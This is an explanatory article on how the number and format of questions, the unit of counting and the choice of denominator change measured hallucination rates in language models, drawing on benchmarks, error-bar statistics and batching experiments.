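# How the number and format of questions change measured hallucination rates in language models

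## What counts as a hallucination, a probe and a run

Large language models, the programs behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, sometimes make false or unsupported claims as fluently as true ones. Researchers call these claims hallucinations. To measure how often a model hallucinates, they ask it questions, check its answers and count the hallucinations. The count depends on the model and the difficulty of the questions, and it can also depend on how many questions the model receives at a time.

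Suppose a tester wants to know how readily a model invents birthdays, and picks ten people so obscure that their birthdays probably don't appear in its training data. Birthdays suit this test because nobody can work them out from other facts. *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, an OpenAI paper, uses them as its example of arbitrary facts, for which the training data contain no pattern to learn. The tester can ask for each birthday in a fresh conversation, or paste all ten names into one numbered list and ask for ten dates. The model, the people and the correct dates are the same both times. If the model invents four dates under one procedure and seven under the other, the difference is due to either chance or the way of asking.

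A *probe* is one test question with a scorable answer, so each of the ten questions is a probe. A *run* is one context, from an empty conversation to its end. The context is all the text the model has to go on, including its own earlier replies. Ten fresh conversations are ten runs of one probe each, a *single-probe design*, while the numbered list is one run of ten probes, a *multi-probe design*. A *format effect* is a change in the result caused only by how the tester puts the questions, with the model and the facts unchanged.

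In this field, "probe" can also mean a small classifier that researchers train on a model's internal activations, the numbers it computes on the way to an answer, to flag hallucinations. *Neural Probe-Based Hallucination Detection for Large Language Models* (2025) is about this kind of probe.

### Which answers to count

Suppose five of the ten replies flatly state a wrong date, one gives a wrong date after "I'm not certain, but perhaps", and four are refusals. The model has hallucinated five, six or ten times, depending on whether the definition the tester follows counts only the flat errors, all the wrong dates, or the refusals as well.

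In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) audited 91 papers on text models with "hallucination" in the title, published at five leading conferences between 2021 and 2025. Of these papers, 40% used the word for any factually incorrect output, however tentative, 35% for a confident or plausible error, 21% for output unfaithful to a document the model had been given, and 4% for output that contradicts itself. They also surveyed 24 first authors of such papers. All but one thought researchers should distinguish hallucination from uncertainty, but only four said their own work did so.

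*HALLUHARD* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) defines hallucination by lack of support rather than by confidence. It counts an output as hallucinated if neither the model's stored knowledge nor the documents in its context support it. The definition excludes faulty reasoning (the paper's example is 1+1=3) and errors learned from outdated training data. In the paper's test, the model must cite a source for each factual claim, and a claim fails if the source is wrong or does not support it, even if the claim is true. One failed claim correctly cited a real paper on a question set called SimpleQA but described the set as covering time-sensitive knowledge, when that paper requires answers that do not change over time.

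Under a definition that covers both approaches, a hallucination is a false or unsupported statement that the model presents as fact. *Abstention*, declining to answer, is therefore not a hallucination. Hedged guesses are harder to classify. Kim and colleagues group them with abstentions as expressed uncertainty, and a tester who instead counts false or unsupported hedged guesses as hallucinations will get a higher count from the same replies.

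An *absent-fact question* asks for something that the supplied text does not contain, so the only right response is to abstain. In *Prompt Design at Scale*, Eliav (2026) built a fictional world of 8,780 named entities and gave five models extracts of up to 512,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). Some of the questions were absent-fact questions, and in 5,760 such trials no model made anything up. However, outright refusals to answer rose from 0% to between 79% and 90% as the extracts approached the length each model could handle. If Eliav had scored every failure to answer as a hallucination, the same replies would have shown a steep rise in hallucination, even though no model had invented anything.

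### The quarrel over "confabulation"

The word *confabulation* is used less consistently. In clinical medicine, it means producing false accounts to fill gaps in memory without intending to deceive, typically as a result of brain damage. Most authors who apply it to language models keep the idea of a gap, but they disagree about how to recognise one from a model's output.

*Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) defines a confabulation as a claim that is both wrong and arbitrary, meaning that it changes with irrelevant details such as the random seed. For example, a model asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib sometimes names the right variant of a protein and sometimes the wrong one, even when its instructions are identical. The definition excludes errors that a model repeats consistently because it learned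 them from bad data. Kim and colleagues, whose paper shares an author, Yarin Gal, with the first, use the word in almost the opposite way. They rephrase the question, vary the instruction and change the sampling settings, and they call an error a confabulation only if no variation corrects it. If some variation does produce the right answer, they call the error a *semantic illusion*, after the people who answer "two" when asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, although the ark was Noah's.

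| Replies when the tester asks again, none of them hedged | Farquhar and colleagues | Kim and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Sometimes right, sometimes wrong | Confabulation | Semantic illusion |
| A different wrong answer each time | Confabulation | Confabulation |
| The same wrong answer each time | Not a confabulation | Confabulation |

Zhou, Medina and Chawla (2025), in *Can LLMs Detect Their Confabulations?*, use the word more loosely, for fluent but incorrect content in general. *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* stays close to Farquhar and colleagues, using it for cases where the model answers without enough knowledge and its answers are therefore arbitrary or inconsistent across samples.

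The labels also depend on the testing procedure. Kim and colleagues first sorted wrong answers using only prompts that demanded an answer, and classed 36% as confabulations and 2% as expressed uncertainty. When they added one instruction that allowed "I don't know", the shares became 4% and 32%. Part of that change follows from the definition, since one admission of uncertainty under any of the prompts stops a question from counting as a confabulation, unless another prompt brings out the right answer. Still, the models had stated many things as fact that they declined to state when given the option.

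For comparing test formats, it is enough to define a confabulation broadly, as a hallucination in which the model makes up an answer it does not have. A test that asks each question only once cannot support a narrower definition, because one wrong birthday does not show whether the model would give the same date, another wrong date or the right one if asked again.

### Why a shared context can matter at all

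A person who fills in a list of ten birthdays could treat each line as a separate task. A language model has no built-in way to do so, because of how it produces text. At each step it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, turns the scores into probabilities and picks one token. It adds that token to the text and repeats the procedure on the longer text, until it picks a special token that marks the end. In the notation of Zhou and colleagues, slightly simplified,

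$$y_t \sim P(\,\cdot \mid p,\; y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

where $p$ is the prompt, $y_t$ is the token the model is about to write and $y_1$ to $y_{t-1}$ are the tokens it has already written. The vertical bar means "given". Everything to the right of it can shift the probabilities, and in the numbered list that includes nine questions about other people and whatever dates the model has already put down for them.

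An example in the same paper shows how much one added sentence can change a model's answer. Zhou and colleagues asked a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, who the president of the United States was. With no added context, it answered Joe Biden, which was out of date but matched its training data. After a sentence stating that an invented person, "Oliver Trump", had won the 2024 election, it named Oliver Trump, with higher token scores than it had given Biden. After a neutral sentence telling it to think about who had won, it abstained, saying it didn't know.

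The full experiment used 3,000 questions and three models, with fifteen sampled answers to each question in each condition. Accurate background passages pushed the share of correct answers per question towards one, and passages altered to mislead pushed it towards zero. Because these passages were about the question being asked, separate evidence is needed to show whether unrelated questions and the model's own earlier answers have a comparable influence, known as *carry-over*.

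### Ways of putting the questions

The clearest names for the options come from survey research, where people have long worried about the order and grouping of questions. Kreutner, Rupprecht and colleagues (2025), in *QSTN*, describe a software framework for giving questionnaires to language models. It has three presentation modes. In *single-item* mode each question gets a new context, and the model has no access to the other questions or answers. In *battery* mode all the questions stand in one prompt and the model answers them in one response. In *sequential* mode the questions follow one another within the same conversation. Single-item is the single-probe design. The other two are the *batched* and *sequential* forms of the multi-probe design, and they do not give the model the same material:

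| Design | QSTN's name | What the model has in context when it writes answer 7 of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Single-probe | Single-item | Question 7 |
| Multi-probe, batched | Battery | All ten questions, answers 1 to 6 |
| Multi-probe, sequential | Sequential | Questions 1 to 7, answers 1 to 6 |

In a batch, the model receives nine other questions before it gives even its first answer. In a sequential run, the first answer has exactly the same input as it would in a single-question run with the same instructions, so sharing a run can affect only the second and later answers.

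People batch questions in large part because it uses fewer tokens. For a questionnaire of 16 items, Kreutner and colleagues needed 723 input tokens in battery mode, 4,288 in single-item mode and 8,216 in sequential mode, where each new call sends the whole conversation again. The mode also affected their results. They measured how closely simulated answers matched those of real American survey respondents, so there were no right answers and the study did not measure hallucination. The largest Llama model came about 8% closer to the spread of opinion within population groups in battery mode than in single-item mode, while one small Gemma model did best with single items.

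A test can resemble a multi-probe test without having a list of questions. The tester makes one open request, such as "write a short biography of this person", and checks every claim in the reply. Each claim works like a probe, except that the model chooses it. Farquhar and colleagues had GPT-4 write about 21 people who were notable enough for a Wikipedia page but had little else about them online, and extracted 150 factual claims to mark true or false. They considered regenerating individual sentences, but a new version might cover the person's profession where the old one had covered family. Instead, they wrote questions that each claim would answer and put those to the model, which in effect turned the open request into a list of probes.

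HalluHard, the benchmark of Fan and colleagues, combines the open request with the sequential design. A second model writes follow-up questions, the model under test receives the entire dialogue at every turn, and its long replies are split into single claims. Ten replies yielded about 120 claims, so it matters whether a hallucination rate is calculated per reply or per claim.

### The same contrast under other names

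No study of language models appears to use the pair "single-probe" and "multi-probe" in the sense given here. In psychology, a "single-probe" test is a type of human working memory test, which *Change detection and repetition detection reflect functionally distinct forms* describes. The evidence has to come from several literatures that rarely cite one another and measure different things.

Wang, Kodner and Rambow (2024), in *Exploring the Zero-Shot Capabilities of LLMs Handling Multiple Problems at once*, use the terms "single-problem" and "multi-problem" prompting, and count the older "batch prompting" as a form of the latter. They measure accuracy on classification and reasoning tasks. A wrong label on a film review lowers accuracy, but few people would call it an invented fact. *TaMPERing with Large Language Models* (2025), a guide for researchers in public administration, uses the number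 of questions per model call. It recommends single questions where cost is no concern, because models show an anchoring bias when several share a prompt, and it advises anyone who combines questions to check the results against a single-question version. Research on conversation uses the terms "single-turn" and "multi-turn", but going from one to the other usually changes the content of the questions as well as their number.

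The closest match in both wording and design is a study of models that read images. In *Multi-Object Hallucination in Vision Language Models*, Chen, Ma and colleagues (2024) marked five objects in a picture and asked a model to name each from a list of 50 classes, either all in one prompt ("multi-object") or in five independent prompts ("single-object"). They report more hallucination overall in the multi-object condition. GPT-4o was an exception on pictures with a random mix of objects, naming 71% correctly when asked about all five together and 61% when asked about them one at a time. The instructions required a class name for every object and allowed no other words, so a model that could not make out an object could not abstain, and Chen and colleagues scored every wrong name as a hallucination.

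## How the unit of counting changes the result

A test with ten probes per run can yield ten times as many hallucinations as a test with one, even if the model behaves the same way in both. Suppose a model has a 5% chance of inventing an answer to any given probe, whatever else is in its context, and a tester does 20 runs. With one probe per run, the model answers 20 probes and invents one answer on average. With ten probes per run, all about different people, it answers 200 and invents ten on average. "Ten hallucinations in 20 runs" sounds much worse than "one hallucination in 20 runs", but the average rate per probe is 5% in both tests.

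### Rates per probe and rates per run

Dividing by the number of probes removes the difference, since 1 in 20 and 10 in 200 are both 5%. A tester can also count runs, and mark a run as failed if it contains at least one hallucination. This is reasonable when a single hallucination can spoil the whole product, such as a made-up precedent in a legal brief. But the failure rate then depends heavily on how many probes each run contains.

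A run stays clean only if the model gets through every probe without inventing anything. If the chance of invention is $p$ for each probe, and the $k$ probes in a run are independent of one another, then

$$P(\text{at least one hallucination in a run}) = 1-(1-p)^k$$

For one probe this is 5%. For ten it is $1 - 0.95^{10}$, or 40%.

| 20 runs, 5% chance per probe | One probe per run | Ten probes per run |
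|---|---|---|
| Probes answered | 20 | 200 |
| Expected hallucinations | 1 | 10 |
| Hallucinations per probe | 5% | 5% |
| Runs with at least one | 5% (1 of 20) | 40% (8 of 20) |
| Chance of no hallucination in the whole test | 36% | under 0.01% |

The same formula applies to long replies that a tester splits into claims. HalluHard replies have about twelve claims each. If each claim had an independent 5% chance of being a hallucination, 46% of such replies would contain at least one. The model's hallucination rate on the same text could therefore be 5% if the tester counts claims or 46% if the tester counts replies.

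A reader who knows only the share of failed runs can estimate the failure rate per probe. If 40% of ten-probe runs failed, the formula gives about 5% per probe. But this calculation is valid only if the probes are independent, and probes in the same run usually aren't.

### Why probes in one run are not independent

Two probes are independent if knowing the result of one doesn't help predict the result of the other. Probes in a shared run are probably not independent. One reason is carry-over, where a model that has invented a date for the first person may be less likely to refuse the second. Probes in one run may also share a topic or a source text, and a model that is weak on one question about 18th-century bishops is probably weak on the next.

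This clustering need not change the expected count. If the model invents all ten answers in one run out of every 20 and none in the others, it still invents 5% of its answers, and the tester still expects ten hallucinations in 200 probes. But only 5% of the runs contain a hallucination. With the rate per probe fixed at 5%, the share of failed runs can therefore be 40%, 5% or something in between, depending on how the errors cluster.

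Statisticians measure the bunching with the correlation within a run, $r$, which is 0 for independent probes and 1 when all the probes in a run succeed or fail together. The beta-binomial, a common model for the cases in between, gives each run its own error rate, drawn at random around the average. With an average error rate of 5% and $r = 0.3$, about 20% of ten-probe runs contain at least one hallucination. Working backwards from that 20% with the formula for independent probes would give 2.2% per probe, less than half the true rate.

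Clustering also reduces how much a tester learns from each probe. Take the total number of hallucinations in a run of $k$ probes. If the probes are independent, the variance of this total, a measure of how much it varies by chance, is $k$ times the variance of a single probe. If they are correlated, each probe also varies together with the $k-1$ others, and each of those pairings adds $r$ times the variance of a single probe. The total variance is therefore larger by a factor known as the *design effect*:

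$$\text{design effect} = 1+(k-1)r$$

With ten probes per run and $r = 0.3$, the design effect is 3.7, so the 200 correlated probes provide about as much information as 200/3.7, or 54, independent ones. That is still more than the 20 probes of the single-probe test, but adding more probes to each run soon gains little. With this correlation, 20 runs can never provide more information than about 67 independent probes (20/0.3), however many probes each run contains.

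The usual way to express this uncertainty is the standard error, the typical distance between a measured rate and the true one. For a rate of 5% on 200 independent probes, it is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.05 \times 0.95}{200}} \approx 1.5 \text{ percentage points}$$

A 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors each way, here from 2% to 8%. With the design effect, the standard error is multiplied by the square root of 3.7, rising to 3.0 points, and the interval runs from zero to about 11%. These intervals are rough at such low counts, and the lower end of the second would fall below zero if it were not cut off there. A tester who ignores the clustering will think the result is almost twice as precise as it is.

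### Error bars in real evaluations

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives a way to calculate the wider error bar without having to guess $r$. Take the score on each question, subtract the average score for the whole test, and add up the differences within each cluster, meaning each group of related questions. If $D_c$ is the total for cluster $c$ and $n$ is the number of questions in the test, then

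$$SE_{\text{clustered}} = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{\sum_{c} D_c^2}$$

If the scores within a cluster are unrelated, their differences from the average tend to cancel out, and the result is close to the ordinary standard error. If the scores rise and fall together, the differences add up and the standard error is larger. For a multi-probe test, each run would be a cluster.

Miller, who works at Anthropic, tried this on the scores of the company's models. On DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, the standard error roughly tripled, from 0.44 to 1.34 points. On RACE-H, a reading test with only three or four questions per passage, it rose only from 0.46 to 0.51. On MGSM, a set of 250 school mathematics problems, each in ten languages, it rose from 0.86 to 1.62. With ten questions to a cluster, that increase implies a correlation of about 0.28, so the 0.3 in the worked example is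 realistic for closely related questions. But Miller's clusters share related content, not a conversation. Answers about ten unrelated birthdays might be less correlated, unless they strongly influence one another.

Repeating the same questions causes a similar problem. If the tester asks about the same ten people in all 20 runs, there are again 200 answers, but they cover only ten people, who may happen to be easier or harder than most. Miller separates the variation between questions from the variation between repeated answers to one question, and repetition reduces only the second. In his example, where the chance of a correct answer is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across questions, asking everything twice cuts the variance by a third, and no number of repeats can cut it by more than two thirds. Twenty repeats would give the tester a good estimate of how the model answers questions about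 those ten people, but a poor one for obscure people in general.

*evalci* (2026), a paper about a software library for comparing evaluations, points out that random sampling can make one model's results on the same questions differ between two runs by more than the published gap between two different models.

### What a count of zero can rule out

The ordinary standard error is useless when the tester finds no hallucinations at all, because the formula then gives an error of zero, as if the rate were known exactly. A better approach is to look for the highest true rate at which a clean result would still be reasonably likely, with 5% as the usual cut-off. For 20 independent probes, that means solving

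$$(1-p)^{20} = 0.05$$

which gives $p \approx 13.9\%$. A handy approximation is three divided by the number of probes, here 15%. So zero hallucinations in 20 single-probe runs is compatible with a model that invents about one answer in seven.

The model in the worked example, with its 5% hallucination rate, would produce no hallucinations in 20 single probes 36% of the time, but would almost certainly produce some in 20 runs of ten questions each. A tester who tried both designs could therefore find none in the first and several in the second, and might conclude that grouping the questions had caused the hallucinations. Ruling out a 5% rate with 95% confidence takes 59 single probes without a hallucination.

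Two hundred probes without a hallucination rule out a hallucination rate above 1.5% if the probes are independent. If the ten probes in each run always had the same result, the 200 would count as only 20 independent probes, and the limit would rise to 14%. The design effect suggests counting them as 54, which gives a rough limit of 5%.

Larger tests are far more informative. Eliav found no inventions in 5,760 absent-fact trials, which would put the rate below about 0.05% if the trials were independent and all five models had the same rate. Both assumptions are generous, because the trials drew on one fictional world and the models differed.

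### Wrong answers as a share of what?

So far the rate per probe has meant hallucinations divided by all the probes asked. One of the most widely quoted hallucination rates uses a different denominator. It comes from AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge run by Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models. The current version has 3,000 private questions, each asked once, according to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking*. The definition on the results page, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, is

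$$\text{hallucination rate} = \frac{\text{incorrect}}{\text{incorrect} + \text{partial answers} + \text{not attempted}}$$

The hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions that the model did not get right, so it excludes correct answers. Accuracy is the share of correct answers among all questions. A third measure, the net score, is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones.

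Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic's strongest generally available model, has the highest accuracy on that page, 79%, and the highest net score, 67. The gap between the two figures means that about 12% of all its answers were wrong. But its "hallucination rate" is 57%, because that rate divides the 12% by the 21% of questions it failed to answer correctly. (The published figures are rounded, so the true rate could be anywhere from 51% to 63%.) Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) lists a rate of 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, which is second in accuracy.

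This kind of rate can rise because a model has learned more. Suppose a model gets 50 of 100 questions right and 10 wrong, and declines 40. Its rate is 10 out of the 50 it didn't get right, or 20%. If it then learns the answers to 30 of the questions it declined, it still gives 10 wrong answers, but now out of only 20 it doesn't get right, so the rate rises to 50%.

The results of four models on the previous version of the test, all published in September 2026, show how much the choice of denominator can change the measured rate. The figures for Gemini 4 Argon and GPT-6 Astra come from Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), and those for the two Claude models come from Artificial Analysis' report on Fable 5.1 (2026). The shares of all questions and the Claude models' net scores follow from the published accuracy and hallucination rates.

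| Model | Correct, of all questions | Wrong, of all questions | Wrong, of questions not answered correctly | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 50% | 7.5% | 15% | 42 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 63% | 19% | 51% | 43 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 65.4% | 22.0% | 63.6% | 43 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 67.2% | 23.8% | 72.6% | 43 |

The net scores are almost identical, but the hallucination rates range from 15% to 73%. Between the two Claude models, the hallucination rate rose by nine points, while the share of wrong answers among all questions rose by less than two points. The extra correct answers exactly offset that increase in wrong answers.

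There is a good case for the narrower denominator. A model that knows nearly everything has few opportunities to make things up, so dividing by all questions would give it a low rate even if it guessed every time it didn't know the answer. Artificial Analysis describes the rate as a measure of the tendency to guess when the model doesn't know the answer, which is different from how often a user will meet a false statement. A low rate isn't evidence of knowledge either. The third-lowest on the results page, 8%, belongs to LFM3-1.7B, a very small model. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) explains that the benchmark's net score penalises a wrong guess more than an abstention because many other tests reward guessing.

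The two denominators are easy to confuse. A DeepLearning.AI news item, *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks*, defines hallucinations on this test as incorrect answers divided by total answers, but gives Gemini 3 Pro Preview 54% accuracy and an 88% hallucination rate. Those can't both be shares of the same total, since they add up to 142%. If the 88% is a share of the 46% of questions the model didn't answer correctly, wrong answers make up about 40% of all questions, which fits the net score of 13 in the same item.

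The narrower denominator, which counts only the questions a model doesn't answer correctly, can distort a comparison of test formats because it can change when the number of invented answers doesn't. A model might get 79 of 100 questions right and 12 wrong when asked one at a time, and decline 9. Asked in a long list, it might give the same 12 wrong answers but also decline 21 questions that it had got right before. Its hallucination rate would fall from 57% (12 of 21) to 29% (12 of 42), even though it invented just as many answers and became less useful. This problem doesn't arise in a test of unknowable birthdays, because there are hardly any correct answers and the two denominators are nearly the same.

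The narrower denominator also leaves fewer observations. With 79% accuracy, only about 630 of the 3,000 questions count toward the hallucination rate, so its standard error is about two percentage points, compared with 0.7 for accuracy.

The choice of questions also affects the result. In October 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) replaced the first version of the dataset with v1.1, removing questions that were public or had become too easy and adding new ones. Most net scores fell, which Artificial Analysis attributes to the change of questions rather than to the models. Gemini 4 Argon's hallucination rate, however, improved from 15% on the old version to 4% on the new one, so figures from the two versions are not comparable.

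### Right once, or right every time

A model that is right 97% of the time will be right on four independent attempts in a row 89% of the time, and on eight in a row 78% of the time. A tester who requires every answer in a series to be correct will therefore report a lower success rate than one who asks once, even though the model is the same.

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark built around this difference. It has 544 questions that are easy for people, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them, grouped into families of four close variants. The team at Google tested 18 models, repeated the questions, and scored the answers in several ways. The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try. They scored 100% when they only had to succeed at least once in several attempts within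 a family. When they had to be right on every repeat and every variant, they averaged 85.8%, ranging from 80.5% to 92.4%. GPT-6.2 Astra had the highest of these scores, according to *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent* (Rojas, 2026).

The choice of score matters far more for weaker models. All 12 models that Kelly and colleagues single out scored at least 98.5% on the lenient measure, which makes them look nearly equal, but the lowest score on the strict measure was 18.6%.

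The strict scores of the best models also show signs of clustered errors. Each family has four variants with at least two attempts at each, which makes at least eight attempts. If errors were independent and occurred at a rate of 3%, at most 78% of families would have no mistakes. The actual average was 85.8%, so the errors must have been concentrated in certain families. The benchmark counts errors of every kind, not only invention, and 73% of the wrong answers were failures of visual perception. The absolute scores also depend on how the team chose the questions. Each family grew out of a question that at least one of five models had got wrong in four attempts, so these are not typical easy questions.

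Repeating questions over a longer period gives similar results, though the figures are less exact. Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, asked leading chatbots the same questions every day for ten weeks, and its staff annotated the repeated answers to 22 questions by hand. Its report, *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, describes accurate answers to many of the questions and clear failures of consistency in "a handful of cases", including a model that abandoned a coherent answer altogether. If a chatbot had an independent 5% chance of getting a question wrong each day, it would have a 97% chance of getting it wrong at least once in 70 days, but a single check would catch the error only one time in 20.

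Other mistakes that Full Fact found look more lasting, such as presenting a rule from one part of the United Kingdom as if it applied everywhere. Repeating the question the next day adds little information about such an error. Asking 22 questions daily for 70 days produces 1,540 answers per chatbot, but if most answers stay the same, the number of independent observations is closer to 22 than to 1,540. An answer may change from one day to the next by chance, because the company updated the chatbot, or because the web pages it draws on changed.

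## Several questions in one prompt

A model may invent answers to a larger share of questions when they are asked together than when each is asked alone, by more than chance or the counting method can explain. One proposed cause is that the questions interfere with one another. Because they are all in the prompt from the start, this could happen even before the model has given any answers that might affect later ones.

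The questions could compete for *attention*, the mechanism by which a language model draws on its context. At each step the model scores every token in the context for relevance and converts the scores $s_i$ into weights that add up to one:

$$w_i = \frac{e^{s_i}}{\sum_j e^{s_j}}$$

Suppose the surname in a birthday question has 100 times the attention weight of any other token. With 20 other tokens in the prompt, it gets 100/120, or 83%, of the total weight. With 200 other tokens, it gets 33%. A model can avoid this dilution by learning to give irrelevant tokens very low scores. If the surname outweighs each of the 200 other tokens by 10,000 to one, it still gets 98%.

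Batching could also reduce the reasoning each question gets, because many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer and have to divide that work among the questions. Another possibility is that one question makes a particular answer to another more likely because the first question's topic and that answer usually appear together in the training data.

These explanations predict different patterns. Dilution should get worse as the questions become longer and more numerous, whatever their subject. A shortage of reasoning effort should affect hard problems most. The effect of association should depend on which questions share the prompt.

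### Five objects in one picture

The closest controlled comparison is ROPE, a test in which Chen and colleagues asked models to name five marked objects in a picture, either together or one at a time. They took the pictures from two public photo collections in which people had already labelled the objects.

In the paper's opening example, GPT-4V was asked to name several kitchen objects at once and called a whisk beside a knife a fork. Knives and forks often appear together, so the model may have associated the knife with a fork. It recognised the whisk when another question mentioned a whisk to the left of the knife, but that question changed the wording as well as the number of objects. The main experiment avoids this problem by offering the same 50 names in both formats.

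The table shows the share of objects that four models named correctly in pictures with a random mix of objects. The "seen" pictures come from the training portions of the photo collections, which the models may have been trained on. The "unseen" pictures come from the portions the collections' makers held back.

| Model | Seen, five together | Seen, one at a time | Unseen, five together | Unseen, one at a time |
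|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-34B | 39.95% | 55.05% | 29.30% | 51.71% |
| GPT-4V | 53.80% | 55.89% | 45.46% | 47.34% |
| GPT-4o | 71.27% | 60.77% | 63.27% | 63.45% |
| MiniCPM-V | 34.75% | 27.42% | 32.96% | 25.56% |

Most of the models that Chen and colleagues tested did worse with five objects at once. GPT-4o, however, scored ten points higher with five objects on the seen pictures, though the format made no difference to its score on the unseen ones. MiniCPM-V did better with five objects on both sets, although it sometimes failed to follow the instructions.

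To find out where the losses came from, Chen and colleagues varied how the models wrote their replies. In the *default* condition, the model wrote the whole reply. In *student forcing*, a program supplied the fixed parts, such as the object numbers, and the model filled in only the names, so it couldn't lose points through bad formatting. In *teacher forcing*, the program also replaced each answer with the correct one before the model went on to the next object, so a mistake on one object couldn't cause mistakes on later ones.

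LLaVA-13B named 28% of the objects in unseen pictures correctly in the default condition, 27% with student forcing, 36% with teacher forcing and 43% when asked about one object at a time. Formatting therefore explains none of the 15-point gap between the default and single-object conditions. Earlier mistakes explain about half of it at most, since teacher forcing also gives the model correct answers to imitate. For the larger LLaVA-34B, student forcing raised the score on seen pictures from 40% to 53%, close to the 55% it reached with single objects, so most of the loss on those pictures seems to come from the format. But student forcing barely changed its score on unseen pictures.

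Accuracy on the first object in each batch is the clearest measure of competition between questions, because the model has no earlier answers to copy or build on. On unseen mixed pictures, LLaVA-34B named the first object correctly 27% of the time in a batch and 48% when asked about it alone. The figures for LLaVA-13B were 30% and 41%. Something about the larger request lowered both models' accuracy before they had written any answers. The smallest version, LLaVA-7B, scored 35% either way.

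Chen and colleagues also sorted pictures by the classes of the five objects. In the homogeneous set all five belong to one class (AAAAA), and in the heterogeneous set all five differ (ABCDE). Every model did worse on the heterogeneous set, and the researchers conclude that mixed requests cause more hallucination. But the two sets contain different pictures, and the heterogeneous ones are harder even when the model is asked about one object at a time. On unseen pictures, LLaVA-34B's score fell from 79% to 18% between the two sets when it named five objects together, and from 78% to 31% when it named them one at a time. The 15-point difference between the 62-point drop and the 47-point drop is a better estimate of the harm from mixing.

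The adversarial set, AAAAB, allows a fairer comparison because the model can be asked about the same odd object last, first or alone. LLaVA-7B named object B correctly in 23% of unseen pictures when asked about it alone and in 19% when it came first of five, a gap that could be chance with 334 pictures. When B came last, after four correct A labels supplied by teacher forcing, the model never named it correctly, and nearly all its wrong answers were A. When the earlier answers were the model's own, it named B correctly in 13% of pictures. It was almost always right by the third A, apparently because it was repeating the previous label rather than identifying the object. The errors on B come more from earlier answers, which a model can treat as examples to imitate, than from competition between questions.

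Direct evidence on attention is limited. LLaVA-13B gave less than 20% of its attention to the picture and the rest to the text, but errors were only slightly more common when the picture's share was lower. This measurement also doesn't show how attention was divided between questions. The wrong answers are more consistent with association, since the model tended to choose classes common in its training data. It also favoured names near the top of the option list.

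### Facts known separately but not together

Association can also lead a model to a wrong answer even when it knows all the relevant facts. Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, wrote descriptions that fit two similar scientists, then added one fact that ruled out one of them. The model had to choose the right person without searching the web. They also asked about the relevant facts in separate questions to check whether the model knew them.

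One study gives the example of a choice between Enrico Fermi and Albert Einstein for a physicist who "did not formulate the theory of special relativity". The description rules out Einstein, but a model may still choose him because his name so often appears with the theory. Across 2,925 questions and eight configurations of GPT, Gemini, Claude and DeepSeek models, the share of wrong choices ranged from 2.50% to 37.23% in the version that relied most on the models' own knowledge. In many of these cases, the model had answered the separate factual questions correctly.

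Hu and colleagues explain this with a model of two competing paths, a shortcut and the path that the prompt supports. In simplified form, their result is

$$\frac{P(\text{shortcut answer})}{P(\text{correct answer})} \gtrsim \frac{\pi_s}{\pi_c} \times \frac{q_s}{q_c}$$

where $\pi_s$ and $\pi_c$ are the frequencies of the two associations in the training data, and $q_s$ and $q_c$ are the chances that each path produces its own answer. If the shortcut association is 20 times as common and the two paths are equally reliable, the model should favour the wrong answer by about 20 to one.

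The derivation assumes that the prompt does not shift the balance between the two candidates. This is a strong assumption, because a model that properly used the decisive fact would violate it. Hu and colleagues say it describes candidates that rarely occur together in the training data, and accept that a model that has learned how the two relate may avoid the error. The formula therefore describes what happens when a model does not use the evidence, but it does not explain why this happens in 37% of cases for one model and 2.5% for another.

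A second set of 500 questions tested everyday choices. For example, someone wants to go to a car wash 50 metres away and asks whether to walk or drive. Many models recommend walking, which leaves the car at home. Error rates on the set ranged from 3.6% for Gemini to 36.4% for DeepSeek. Hu and colleagues count such errors as hallucinations, although many are failures of reasoning rather than false claims.

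These experiments combine several facts in one question rather than batching several questions, so they show only that a model can recall each fact separately and still fail to use it when a question combines them. If a tester splits a compound question into separate factual questions, the errors may disappear because the task is easier, and the tester may wrongly conclude that the model hallucinates less.

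### Batches of simple text questions

The text experiments began as a way to save money. In *Batch Prompting*, Cheng, Kasai and Yu (2023) gave OpenAI's Codex model twelve worked examples followed by a batch of questions, so the examples didn't have to be repeated for each question. They compared this with asking one question at a time on ten datasets covering common sense, arithmetic and language understanding. Accuracy rose on four datasets and fell on six. The changes ranged from a gain of 3.0 points to a loss of 4.0, with an average loss of about one point.

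This comparison makes batching look better than it is, because Cheng and colleagues reported results for the best batch size on each dataset, and picking the highest of several noisy scores biases the result upwards. Accuracy usually fell as batches grew, and it dropped markedly at six questions per batch on four of the five datasets for which they plotted batch size. The largest gain came from a dataset on which they used only 300 questions. With a sample that small, the standard error is nearly three points, which makes the gain hard to distinguish from chance.

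One of their follow-up tests fits the dilution explanation. They asked questions about tables and varied how much of each table the prompt included, from an average of 24 tokens to 216. Larger batches reduced accuracy most with the longest tables. But accuracy on single questions was also highest with those tables, so it had more room to fall.

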